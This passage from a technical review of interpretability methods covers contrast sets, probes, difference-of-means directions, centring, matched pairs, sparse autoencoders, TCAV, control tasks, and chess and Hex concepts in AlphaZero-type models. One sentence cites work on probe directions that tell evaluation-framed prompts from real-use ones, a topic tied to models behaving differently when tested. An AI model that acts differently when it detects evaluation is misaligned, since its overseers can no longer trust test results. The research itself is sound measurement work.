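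Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the model relies on memorised patterns. They may be right, but the labelling criteria changed along with the openings. The original positions had to have a knight move as the solution, whereas the new ones had to be clear examples of the concept. Training on the Chess960 positions hardly helped the best probe (72.49%), so the new positions may just be harder to read, though 40 examples are very few to train on. A cleaner comparison would have the same people label both sets by the same written rule.

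### Where the examples come from

| Source | Main attraction | Typical error | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values computed by a program | Any number of labels, all consistent | The code tests something simpler than the definition | Have an expert check cases where the two could differ |
| Routine expert records | Real cases that experts have already judged | No label may mean that nobody looked, or that nobody wrote it down | Have experts relabel a sample of the "absent" cases |
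| Examples curated by experts | Clear positives | The examples are few, unusually clear and alike in unintended ways | Look for traits that all the positives share, and test on ordinary cases |
| Text written by a language model | Cheap examples of almost anything | The wording gives the concept away, or the concept isn't really there | See how well word counts alone do |

A program can label examples consistently without capturing the concept the labels are named after. The AlphaZero study counts any function of the position as a concept. This is harmless for a pair of bishops, which a program can check for directly, but "mobility" is defined by whatever formula an engine designer wrote for it.

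Curated sets also go out of date. Positions were accepted into the Strategic Test Suite only if at least two top engines chose the same best move, after nearly six hours of analysis. Years later, in *Strategic Test Suite (STS)*, jomega gave the much stronger Stockfish 14 three seconds per position, and it chose a different move from the listed one in 220 of the 1,500. Some of those will be Stockfish's mistakes, and a position can illustrate a theme even if its listed solution is second best. Still, a 15% disagreement rate justifies rechecking the labels before training on them.

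Language models often name a concept even when asked not to. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, asked one to write short texts that used mathematical concepts without naming them, and 38% of the texts named the concept anyway. Gangloff then built concept vectors, which are directions computed from average activations, and measured how well they separated each concept's texts from all the others. The AUC was 0.72 to 0.79 across four models. The same procedure applied to word statistics, with no language model involved, reached 0.98. When word statistics can separate the texts this well, the contrast set can't show that a model represents anything beyond vocabulary. For a separate set about emotions, Gangloff dropped every text that named its concept. This helps, but related words can still reveal the concept.

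### The negatives define the concept

Gangloff also compared different negatives for 136 of the mathematical concepts. A vector was the average activation for a concept's texts minus the average for some other texts. When a single baseline supplied those other texts, vectors for unrelated concepts came out nearly parallel. Gangloff gives their mean cosine as 0.68 to 0.84, although the highest value in the paper's own table is 0.82. (A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 that they are at right angles.)

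This happens because the baseline differs from all the concepts in the same way. One baseline consisted of texts about subjects such as cooking and law. Texts about rings and texts about triangles have little in common, but both differ from a recipe because they are mathematical. Suppose each concept's vector is the sum of a shared part of length 2 and a distinct part of length 1, with the distinct parts at right angles to the shared part and to each other. The cosine between any two of these vectors is then 0.8.

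A baseline of generic mathematics helped only a little, because the concept texts still had something in common. The resulting vectors captured the style of a mathematical derivation along with the concepts. When Gangloff added them to a model's activations at high strength, 94% of the words the model wrote were connectives such as "so" and "therefore".

Centring, which subtracts the average over all the concepts and so removes whatever they share, worked better. It automatically makes the mean cosine zero, so that zero isn't evidence of better vectors, but the vectors also performed better in tests. On one of the models, the AUC for picking out a concept's own texts was 0.75, up from 0.60 with the non-mathematical baseline and 0.67 with the generic one. The AUC for telling a concept's parent (as "group" is to "abelian group") from an unrelated concept improved more, from 0.63 and 0.78 to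 0.90.

Centring uses the rest of the inventory as the negatives for each concept. If a team adds fifty algebra concepts to its inventory, every concept's vector shifts slightly, which is another reason to give the inventory a version number.

However, centring doesn't supply near misses, and Gangloff found that the vectors failed on them. A group is, roughly, a collection of things with a way of combining them, and in an abelian group the order of combination doesn't matter. The integers under addition form an abelian group, while the ways of rearranging three objects form a group in which order does matter. Yet texts about the rearrangements scored higher on the "abelian group" vector than texts about the integers.

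Gangloff then built vectors from short questions about whether an object belonged to a category, subtracting the activations for objects that didn't belong from the activations for objects that did. On questions about objects not used to build them, the new vectors separated members from non-members with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.89, while the old ones had been close to chance. The improvement can't be attributed to the negatives alone, because Gangloff also changed the kind of text and the word at which the activations were read. On longer texts, the new vectors still got at most two of the six closest comparisons right.

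### When one topic dominates

Centring removes what the examples of all the concepts have in common, but not what is peculiar to one concept's examples, such as a topic that dominates them. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested the effect of a dominant topic with ten concepts. They built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one in which about 90% of the examples came from a single topic. They then steered a model by adding the resulting directions to its activations while it wrote, and had a language model rate the text from 0 to 2 for a combination of concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction.

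With the lopsided data, the score of the centred directions fell from 0.565 to 0.306. They mostly pointed at the topic, with a cosine of 0.849 to the topic's own direction. A corrected method scored 0.543 on the same data, 88% of its score on the natural mix, and its directions had a cosine of only 0.071 with the topic's.

The correction relies on the examples of the other concepts. Xenos and colleagues measure how far each concept's examples spread from the common centre in every direction (the mean squared distance), and record this in a matrix *S*. They then look for the directions in which

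*S*(target) − *r* × average *S*(other concepts)

is largest, where *r* sets the penalty for spread that the other concepts share. They keep the part of the target's centred vector that lies along the best of these directions and throw the rest away.

In a made-up example, the spread along the topic direction is 4 for the target concept and 5 for the other concepts, whose examples cover many topics. If *r* is 1, the difference is −1, so the method removes the topic direction. Along a direction that belongs to the concept, the spread is 3 for the target and 0.5 for the others. The difference is 2.5, so the method keeps that direction.

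The main attraction of this correction is that it doesn't need topic labels. Where labels do exist, deleting the topic direction did even better (0.583). But the correction works only if the unwanted feature varies among the other concepts' examples. If chest drains appeared only in the images of collapsed lungs, the method would keep the drain as part of the concept. The experiment is also small, and its scores describe steered text, not the accuracy of a probe. The cosines are more relevant for reading a concept from a model, because a probe that points mostly at the topic will mostly measure the topic.

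### Matched pairs

Preventing such imbalances is usually better than correcting them, and the most direct way is to build each positive example together with its own negative. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues did this in *What are They Thinking?* (2026) for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They took 30,000 short passages from old books as templates and wrote a definition of each concept. A language model then imitated the structure of each passage twice, once with the concept and once without it. From one template, the model wrote about a man who aims for a million followers (with ambition) and a woman who needs her followers to see something (without ambition).

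The language model then used a second prompt to relabel every example from the definition alone. Abdelwahab and colleagues revised that prompt until the model's labels matched human labels more than 90% of the time on at least 360 examples. Finally, they kept only the pairs whose two members had opposite labels, so that no sentence structure was more common under one label than the other. Up to one label in ten could still be wrong, and the filter probably removes many of the borderline cases that a near-miss test needs.

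In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) applied pairing on a much larger scale, to 1,036 concepts related to AI safety. They gave each concept an opposite and a one-sentence description of the contrast. A language model invented a setup and then wrote two stories from it, one for each side. Combining five languages, ten genres, ten setups and two language models gave 1,000 stories per side, for about $0.48 per pair of concepts.

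Scherbakov and colleagues measure a concept and its opposite as a pair, since the concept's direction changes when its opposite changes. This seems right, because courage as opposed to cowardice is different from courage as opposed to recklessness. Their results also suggest how many examples a team needs. Eight stories per side were enough to sort new stories fairly well, with median AUCs of 0.81 to 0.93, but two directions built from separate sets of eight per side had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, the cosine similarity was 0.91 to 0.93.

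*Same Evidence, Different Target* (Kong and Li, 2026) uses 49 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair give the same evidence word for word but ask different causal questions, and the evidence is relevant to only one of them. For example, the evidence might be that two groups of schools had similar trends in sixth-grade mathematics before one group started a new programme. This supports a comparison of their sixth-grade results, but not of their ninth-grade results. A probe gets credit for a pair only if it labels both prompts correctly, so a probe that relies only on how favourable the evidence sounds gets no credit.

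Probes on three language models got 18 to 21 of the 49 pairs right. Two human reviewers, working independently, both gave the intended labels to both prompts in 45 pairs. The development data came in 18 groups, each containing prompts about one scenario, and Kong and Li kept each group together whenever they split the data. On one of the models, they also tested the probe with parts of the prompt removed. With only the evidence, it could not get any pairs right because the two inputs in each pair were identical. It also got none right in a more informative control that kept the question and removed the evidence.

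### What pairing can't control

Pairing controls only for the features that the writer holds constant. If a language model writes the pairs and tends to give deceptive characters unhappy endings, the "deception" direction will also encode unhappy endings. Adding more pairs makes the direction more stable but doesn't remove this error. Scherbakov and colleagues found that directions from two halves of their stories had a cosine similarity above 0.99, which shows that the direction is reproducible but not that it represents the intended concept.

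They also ran harder tests, building directions without one language, one genre or one of the two language models. These directions still sorted the stories that had been left out almost perfectly, but all of the stories were produced by the same method. To test the directions on real text, they searched large samples of chat and web pages, took up to 128 of the highest-scoring candidates for each side of each concept and had another language model check them. Every concept had at least one confirmed example, and about nine in ten had 64 or more. High-scoring text therefore often contains the concept, but this test didn't measure how many examples the directions missed. Pairing a concept with its opposite also makes scores on ordinary text hard to interpret, since a text may score higher on honesty only because it contains less deception.

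Changing one detail in a prompt can also change whether it matches words elsewhere in the prompt. In the schools example, the word "sixth-grade" appears in both the evidence and the matching question, while the other question has "ninth-grade". A model could match the repeated word without understanding why the grade matters. Kong and Li's simple text classifiers recovered at most four pairs, but this doesn't rule out word matching, because such classifiers are poor at detecting whether two parts of a prompt share a word. The pairs in which Kong and Li change the type of effect or the underlying assumption are probably harder to solve by matching words.

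In images, the edit itself can go wrong, as with the unintended enlarged hearts in the X-rays that Cooke and colleagues edited.

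## How is a concept direction computed and scored?

The activations for a contrast set form two clouds of points, one for the examples with the concept and one for the examples without it, in a space that can have thousands of dimensions. A concept direction points from the cloud without the concept towards the cloud with it. Different methods for computing this direction can give different results, sometimes very different ones.

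### Logistic probes and differences of means

A logistic probe turns an activation *a* into a probability:

P(concept | *a*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*a* + *b*))

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *a*. The probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, which gives *w*·*a*. The offset *b* determines how large that sum must be before the probability passes 50%. Training chooses the *w* and *b* that make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights so that the probe doesn't fit chance patterns in the training data. The trained weights *w* are the concept direction.

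The difference of means needs no training:

*d* = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ is the average activation of the positive examples and μ₋ that of the negatives. A new example's score is *d*·*a* / ‖*d*‖, its position along the direction, where ‖*d*‖ is the length of *d*. For either method, the researcher scores examples that played no part in computing the direction and reports the AUC.

The two methods can give different directions even when nothing is wrong with the data. Suppose a layer has only two dimensions. The concept adds 2 to axis 1 and nothing to axis 2. The brightness of the image, which is unrelated to the concept, adds the same varying amount to both axes. If both groups are equally bright on average, the difference of means is (2, 0), exactly what the concept adds. But scores along that direction are noisy because they include the brightness. With weights of (1, −1), the brightness cancels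 and the score depends only on the concept, so a logistic probe will end up near those weights, about 45 degrees from the difference of means.

Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, call the classifier's direction a filter and the difference of means a pattern. In a two-dimensional simulation, *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found that the filter diverged from the true concept direction, while the pattern recovered it. A logistic probe is therefore better for measuring how well a concept can be read, and the difference of means is better when the direction itself matters, as in comparing two concepts or steering. A compromise, Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), corrects the difference of means for shared variation such as brightness, where the matrix Σ records how the activations vary within the groups.

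For rare concepts, the number of negative examples also matters. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes for spam and for dishonest answers. With one to ten positive examples, using hundreds or thousands of negatives raised the AUC by about 0.05 compared with using as many negatives as positives. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was less than 0.01.

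### A direction that leans towards a hospital

Now suppose the data have a flaw. In a set of chest X-rays, axis 1 is the concept and axis 2 responds to a marker that one hospital prints on its images. The positives average (2, 1) and the negatives average (0, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 1). This direction tilts about 27 degrees (arctan 1/2) from the concept axis towards the marker axis.

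These averages could arise if the concept adds 2 on axis 1, the marker adds 2 on axis 2, and half of the positives but none of the negatives have the marker. The table gives the scores that different X-rays would then get.

| X-ray | Activation | Score along (2, 1) | Score along (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept and marker | (2, 2) | 2.68 | 2 |
| Concept only | (2, 0) | 1.79 | 2 |
| Marker only | (0, 2) | 0.89 | 0 |
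| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Along the direction that leans towards the marker, the marker alone scores half as high as the concept alone. A logistic probe has the same weakness. With almost no penalty on its weights, it would point along axis 1 here, because axis 1 separates the groups perfectly. With a stronger penalty, it would lean towards the marker. In real data the groups usually overlap, and the marker then helps the probe tell them apart.

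If half of the negatives also have the marker, they average (0, 1), and the difference of means becomes (2, 0), which no longer leans toward the marker. Corbetta and colleagues build balanced examples for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. They paste patches with a lesion onto healthy images to make positives, and patches of healthy tissue to make negatives.

When balancing isn't possible, joint regression can help. Instead of comparing two groups for each concept, it estimates the directions of all the labelled concepts together. Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, use the formula

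*B* = (*Y*ᵀ*Y*/*n* + α*I*)⁻¹ *Y*ᵀ*A*/*n*

where *n* is the number of examples, *Y* is a table of labels with a row for each example and a column for each concept, and *A* is the table of their activations, both with column averages subtracted. The ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places, and *I* is the identity matrix. The penalty α keeps the answer stable when concepts are rare or nearly always occur together. Each row of *B* is the direction for one concept.

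Suppose the X-rays include equal numbers of positives and negatives, and *Y* has one column for the concept and one for the marker. With α = 0, the regression gives (2, 0) for the concept and (0, 2) for the marker. In effect, it compares positives and negatives that have the same marker status. Among X-rays without the marker, positives average (2, 0) and negatives average (0, 0). The penalty restores some of the lean, and with α = 0.1 the concept's direction leans about 13 degrees.

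If nobody recorded the marker, *Y* has only the concept column, and with α = 0 the regression gives (2, 1) again. Zhou and Gerych acknowledge that their directions control only for concepts in their dictionary. If every positive had the marker and no negative did, nothing in the data would distinguish the marker from the concept.

On photographs of everyday objects with 256 labelled concepts, switching from group means to joint regression reduced the overlap between directions, measured as the root mean square of their cosines, from 0.171 to 0.111. The full method, which trains small add-on networks to pull the directions apart but leaves the model itself unchanged, reduced it to 0.057. But group means detected the concepts better, with an average AUC of 0.907 against 0.868 for the full method. A direction that also responds to things that accompany a concept can have a higher AUC, because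 those things are evidence of the concept as long as the new images resemble those used to compute the direction.

### Matching features to the list

A sparse autoencoder gives a researcher directions that nobody chose. It approximately rebuilds an activation *a* as *Wz* + *c*, where *z* lists the feature values (most of them zero), each column of *W* is one feature's direction and *c* is a constant. To match a feature to a listed concept, the researcher scores every feature against the concept's labels and keeps the best:

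*i*\* = the feature *i* for which score(*zᵢ*, *y*) is highest

where *zᵢ* is the value of feature *i* across the examples, *y* holds the labels, and the score can be an AUC, a correlation or an F1 score.

The researcher has to choose the feature using one part of the data and report its score on another. Suppose a dictionary had 65,536 features whose values were independent random numbers, and the contrast set had eight positives and eight negatives. Each feature would have a 1 in 12,870 chance of ranking all the positives above all the negatives, so about five features would have a perfect AUC by luck.

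*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) split the data this way to look for 167 attributes, such as pregnancy and allergy, that experts had marked in the entry requirements of 1,000 clinical trials. The best feature had an F1 score above 0.5 for 58 of the attributes, compared with five for single neurons and 19 for a random dictionary of the same size. The random dictionary is the more useful comparison because it shows how many attributes can be matched just by having many directions to choose from.

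A model can have a concept even when no single feature matches it well. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) studied a model trained on particle detector data. A linear probe predicted errors in the reconstructed angle with an AUC of 0.925, but no single feature passed the paper's tests for that task. One reason is that an autoencoder often divides a concept among several features. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known tense, voice, sentiment and subject area, and found that a probe's performance generally improved until it had about ten features.

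Mueller and colleagues also compared single autoencoder features with supervised probes. For each concept, they took the highest correlation that any feature had with the labels, then averaged these values over the concepts. They made some concepts occur together in the training data, as if most sentences about science were also positive in tone. Probes did better than the autoencoders, usually by a wide margin, until the correlation between concepts reached 0.9. They recommend supervised methods when the concepts are known in advance, as they are for anyone with a concept inventory.

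Earlier comparisons had similar results. In *AxBench* (2025), the difference of means and a linear probe were among the three best methods for detecting concepts in text, and five supervised methods beat ordinary sparse autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues expected autoencoders to help in difficult conditions, including scarce data and wrong labels. The autoencoders sometimes helped on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent gain. Autoencoders may be more useful for steering, since *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that they can beat simple baselines at it.

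Single features did come close to the probes in the hospital-summary study described earlier, perhaps because its broad disease categories are more likely to have a feature of their own. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also combined the two approaches. They took the difference between the average feature values of notes inside and outside a chapter, and converted it back into a direction:

*v* = *W*(z̄₊ − z̄₋)

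where z̄₊ and z̄₋ are the two averages. If the autoencoder rebuilt every activation perfectly, this would be identical to the ordinary difference of means. Any advantage of *v* must therefore come from what the autoencoder leaves out. It also shows which features the direction is made of, so an expert can look through them and may notice one that responds to something irrelevant.

An inventory should therefore use supervised directions for measurement. Features are more useful for finding out what a direction contains or for discovering concepts that aren't on the list.

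### Does the output respond to the direction?

None of these scores shows whether the model's answer depends on the concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to test this, called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which became the starting point for much of the field. A concept activation vector is a concept direction. Kim and colleagues obtained theirs from a linear classifier that separated a concept's examples from random images.

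Let *g*(*a*) be the score that the model's later layers give to some class, such as "zebra", when the activation is *a*. If *d* is the concept direction, scaled to length 1, the directional derivative for an image *x* is

*S*(*x*) = ∇*g*(*a*)·*d*

The gradient ∇*g*(*a*) lists how fast the zebra score rises as each number in the activation rises, so *S*(*x*) is how fast the zebra score rises when the activation moves a tiny step in a concept direction such as "striped". The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which *S*(*x*) is positive. A TCAV score near 1 means that moving the activation slightly towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for nearly all of these images.

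Any set of images, even a meaningless one, yields a direction, and a random direction should score about 0.5 on average. Kim and colleagues therefore recomputed each concept's direction many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random images as negatives each time. They kept the concept only if a t-test showed that its average score differed from 0.5. This removed some false results, including a layer where "dotted" had appeared to matter for zebras. However, a difference can be statistically significant but trivially small. If the scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs is more than four standard errors from 0.5 and would pass the test.

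Kim and colleagues checked the method against a known answer by training networks on pictures with captions written on them, some of which were wrong. They then removed the captions to see whether each network had relied on the picture or the caption, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. They also applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic retinopathy. For the most severe grade, the relevant findings scored high and an irrelevant one scored low. For the mild grade, a kind of aneurysm more typical of the next grade up also scored high, and the model did often grade mild cases too severely. The doctor they consulted wanted to tell the model to give that finding less weight.

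A leaning direction can produce a false positive. If a grader uses only the hospital marker, its gradient is (0, 1) for every X-ray. The difference of means from the earlier example, scaled to length 1, is (0.89, 0.45). The directional derivative is therefore 0.45 for every image, and the TCAV score is 1, the maximum, even though the model never uses the concept. The derivative along the balanced direction, (1, 0), is 0, so the false positive disappears. Repeating the test 500 times wouldn't reveal the problem, because each new batch of negatives would still have fewer markers than the positives.

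TCAV also uses only the sign of the derivative, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) instead averages the cosine between the concept direction and the gradient, which reflects how closely they align. *ConEx* also scores whether a direction matches its concept, by averaging the cosine between the direction and the activations of examples that have the concept. This score is less convincing because it ignores examples without the concept, so a direction that captured something common to all images could score well.

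### Would another sample give the same direction?

Repeating TCAV with different random images can change the concept direction and therefore the score, for example from 0.7 to 0.5. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, the variance of a direction computed by logistic regression or difference of means falls in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random negatives. Experiments on images, text, tables and models that combine images with text agreed with the theory.

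To their surprise, the variance of the TCAV score often didn't keep falling in the same way, but levelled off after an initial drop. They attribute this to images whose directional derivative is close to zero, because a minute change in the direction can flip its sign. Averaging over *s* independent runs divides the variance by *s*. They recommend the difference of means with as many negatives as possible for a stable direction, and several runs of moderate size for a stable TCAV score.

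Their theory treats the positive examples as fixed, but experts could have supplied different ones, and positives are usually scarcer than negatives. If both groups are equally spread out, the variance in the difference of means due to sampling both groups is roughly proportional to 1/*n* + 1/*N*, where *n* is the number of positives and *N* is the number of negatives. With 50 positives, increasing the negatives from 300 to 3,000 reduces this variance by only 13%.

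A probe can also be accurate while its direction is mostly noise. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained probes on 32 pairs of examples in a space of 2,048 dimensions, where many different directions can separate so few points. To check for this, the paper resampled the 32 pairs with replacement 200 times and retrained the probe each time. It counts a direction as stable if the retrained directions have an average cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original. This test is lenient because every retrained probe draws on the same 32 pairs.

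Using examples from another source is a harder test. In *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025) computed directions for atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung, in two large collections of chest X-rays, NIH and CheXpert. Each direction came from 250 images with the condition and 250 without. The table gives the average cosines between single directions, then between averages of several directions.

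| Comparison | Single directions | Averaged directions |
|---|---|---|
| Within NIH | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| Within CheXpert | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| NIH with CheXpert | 0.10 | 0.41 |

Maksudov and colleagues conclude that the directions are stable and generalize across datasets. Stability is a fair conclusion for the averaged directions, but the evidence that they generalize is weaker. The cosine of 0.41 between the two collections' directions is far above the value for random directions, which is about 0, so the collections have something in common. But the directions are still 66 degrees apart. Sampling noise explains little of the difference, because averaging leaves hardly any noise within each collection. If the averages came from separate images, the standard correction for the remaining noise, 0.41/0.97, raises the cosine only to 0.42. The rest is a consistent difference between the collections,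 perhaps in their patients, their machines or the software that extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. The comparison also covered only one condition, atelectasis, and the cosines don't measure how well a direction from one collection would detect it in the other.

In language models, a concept's direction can also depend on the examples used to compute it. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) computed directions that separate tasks framed as an evaluation from the same tasks framed as real use. Two directions from different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995 when the surrounding wording was the same, but 0.37 when it differed. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), two datasets meant to capture an object's orientation gave directions with a cosine of at most 0.20. A team should therefore compute each direction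 from at least two independent sources and report both the cosine between them and how well each direction detects the concept in the other source's examples.

### Control tasks

A flexible probe may get its score by memorising examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of the language model ELMo. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. Because the tags follow no rule, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

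| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same network with 10 hidden units instead of 1,000 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags. But the larger network can learn almost any labels for these words, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo organises words by part of speech. The linear probe's 97.2% is better evidence, although its 71.2% accuracy on random tags shows that it still memorises a lot.

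A high control score doesn't always mean that the probe is too flexible. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a different kind of probe that got 74% on random tags. That score would make it the least selective of the paper's probes, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random labels must come from the probe alone. The model's activations may make words easy to tell apart, which any probe can use. Hewitt and Liang's results fit this explanation. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because word identity is easier to read in the first layer.

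Each random label should therefore cover a whole group of examples that the probe might recognise, such as all the positions from one chess game. If a probe trained on these labels can predict them for new positions from the same games, it can recognise games. Its score for knight outposts is then suspect unless each game was entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Shuffling every label independently is a weaker check. The AUC on new examples should then fall to 0.5, and a higher value points to a mistake in the evaluation, such as using the test data to choose the best of many layers.

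Shuffling labels within groups is more informative. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which intermediate states of a model's reasoning would lead to a correct answer when patched into the model. Early states succeeded more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but removed any other relationship between states and labels. All 50 main probes did better than this control, by an average of 0.28 AUC in one model and 0.26 in the other.

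The same control would work for hospitals. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of X-rays, and the concept appears in 80% of one hospital's images but only 20% of the other's. Even with the labels shuffled within each hospital, a probe that detects only the hospital can reach an AUC of 0.80. A probe trained on the real labels with an AUC of 0.90 is therefore 0.40 above chance but only 0.10 above that control.

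## Which concepts of expert players are found in game-playing models?

Board games suit this kind of testing better than medicine. Players have agreed names for many concepts, such as the pin, where a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable piece behind it. A program can often check whether a position contains a concept, so researchers can label 100,000 positions without the disagreements that arise among dermatologists. They can also measure how well a model plays, from its results or by comparing its moves with a stronger program's. Some of the best models learned only by playing against themselves, so any human concepts they have weren't copied from people.

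### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero's neural network takes a chess position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. A search program uses both to look ahead. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues probed the network without the search.

The researchers took some of their concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for material (the value of each side's pieces), mobility, king safety, threats, space and other features. Stockfish's total score for a position was another target. The researchers also programmed 116 narrower concepts themselves, including forks, pins and many features of pawn structure.

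McGrath and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each concept, at each of the network's 20 layers and at many points in a training run of a million steps. Each layer has 16,384 numbers, so they used a penalty that pushes most of a probe's weights to zero. For concepts with a continuous value, the score was

r² = 1 − (sum of the probe's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

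An r² of 0.75 means that the probe's squared errors add up to a quarter of those from always guessing the concept's average value. For yes-or-no concepts, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. As controls, they also trained probes to predict the concept from the raw board, and others to predict random numbers in place of the concept's values.

At first, the probes could hardly read Stockfish's total score. It quickly became readable after step 16,000, and from step 64,000 the r² was above 0.75 after ten layers. Progress levelled off around step 128,000. Many other concepts began to improve around step 32,000, and a second training run gave similar results. Each side's piece count was readable from the start because it is easy to get from the board. The bishop pair became readable late, and *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in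 a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), which summarises the plots, reports that it was clearest very late in training, in the middle to late layers.

Probes for whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move became more accurate through the network's layers. McGrath and colleagues infer that the network looks at least one move ahead even without the search program.

Some concepts, such as the number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop, were hard to read even in the best layer, and the scores for a few stayed near zero. A disproportionate share of these concepts involved pawns, which may be due to the probes. There are usually more pawns on the board than any other type of piece, and a probe with few non-zero weights can't cover them all. Such a probe might also learn to detect an attack on the queen only on the squares where queens are most often attacked. It would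 then score below 1 even if the network contained the information for every square.

An imperfect probe score can also mean that AlphaZero and Stockfish evaluate a position differently. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of them, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore the possible capture because its search plays out exchanges before applying the formula.

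They also tried to predict AlphaZero's own estimate of the result from six of the Stockfish concepts. Material began to contribute to the prediction at about training step 16,000, and king safety, threats and mobility from step 32,000. Space began to contribute late, and its weight stayed small. When they used only piece counts, the weights settled close to the textbook piece values after about 128,000 steps. This method comes closer to showing what the network uses, but it still finds only correlations. The estimate could depend on something that merely occurs alongside king safety.

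### What Kramnik saw in the games

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and a co-author of the paper, judged AlphaZero's progress from 100 randomly chosen games from each of three matches between versions at different points in training. He gave his opinion before seeing any of the other results.

| Versions | What Kramnik noticed |
|---|---|
| 16,000 and 32,000 steps | The later version understood what the pieces were worth, while the earlier one lost material in bad exchanges |
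| 32,000 and 64,000 steps | The later version judged king safety better in unbalanced positions |
| 64,000 and 128,000 steps | The later version knew better which attacks would work, so it could accept a sacrifice, defend and win |

This roughly matches the order in which the concepts began to predict AlphaZero's estimates, with material first and king safety later. Probes can't show that these changes affected the games, but Kramnik's comments are evidence that they did. His comments are one player's opinion, though, and another grandmaster might have picked out other themes.

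Kramnik also remarked that AlphaZero seemed to learn tactics before positional play. To check this, McGrath and colleagues had successive versions play 1,000 games from ten sharp openings and 1,000 from ten quiet ones. Between training steps 32,000 and 64,000, AlphaZero gained 365 Elo points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. (A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent scores about 76% against them.) Between steps 64,000 and 128,000, it gained 152 and 123. The first difference, 22 points, could be chance. If AlphaZero had learned tactics first, it should also have gained more in the quiet openings later, but it gained less. McGrath and colleagues treat the result as circumstantial evidence, which may overstate its strength.

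### Pairing each probe with a test of play

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) checked more directly whether a program can use the concepts that probes find. They studied an AlphaZero-type program that plays Hex on a 9×9 board. Players take turns filling cells, and each tries to build an unbroken chain between two opposite sides of the board.

The nine concepts came from guides to the game. The simplest is the bridge, which is two pieces of one colour with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of those cells, the player can fill the other, so the pieces are effectively connected. Six others also concern connecting pieces or stopping the opponent from doing so. The remaining two concern where not to play. A dead cell can't affect the result whoever fills it, and a captured cell in effect already belongs to one player.

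For each concept, Lovering and colleagues generated about 2,500 boards. On the boards without the concept, they scattered the pieces that would have formed it. They also trained control probes on boards whose cells had all been rearranged in the same way, which kept the information but made the patterns meaningless in Hex. The concepts were generally easier to detect from the real boards. The difference was small for ladders, which run along the edge of the board, perhaps because they have so few possible arrangements that a probe can recognise them even on the rearranged boards.

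The tests of play used positions where a player who has the concept is certain to win. For the bridge, the researchers joined both ends to Black's sides of the board and extended White's chain up to the gap. White then fills one of the two cells, and Black has to fill the other or lose. By the end of training, the program could use all seven connecting and blocking concepts to win. For dead and captured cells, the researchers tested whether the program avoided filling them for the rest of the game, and it failed 25% of the time. The probes for these two concepts were also weaker.

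### When the probe and the test disagree

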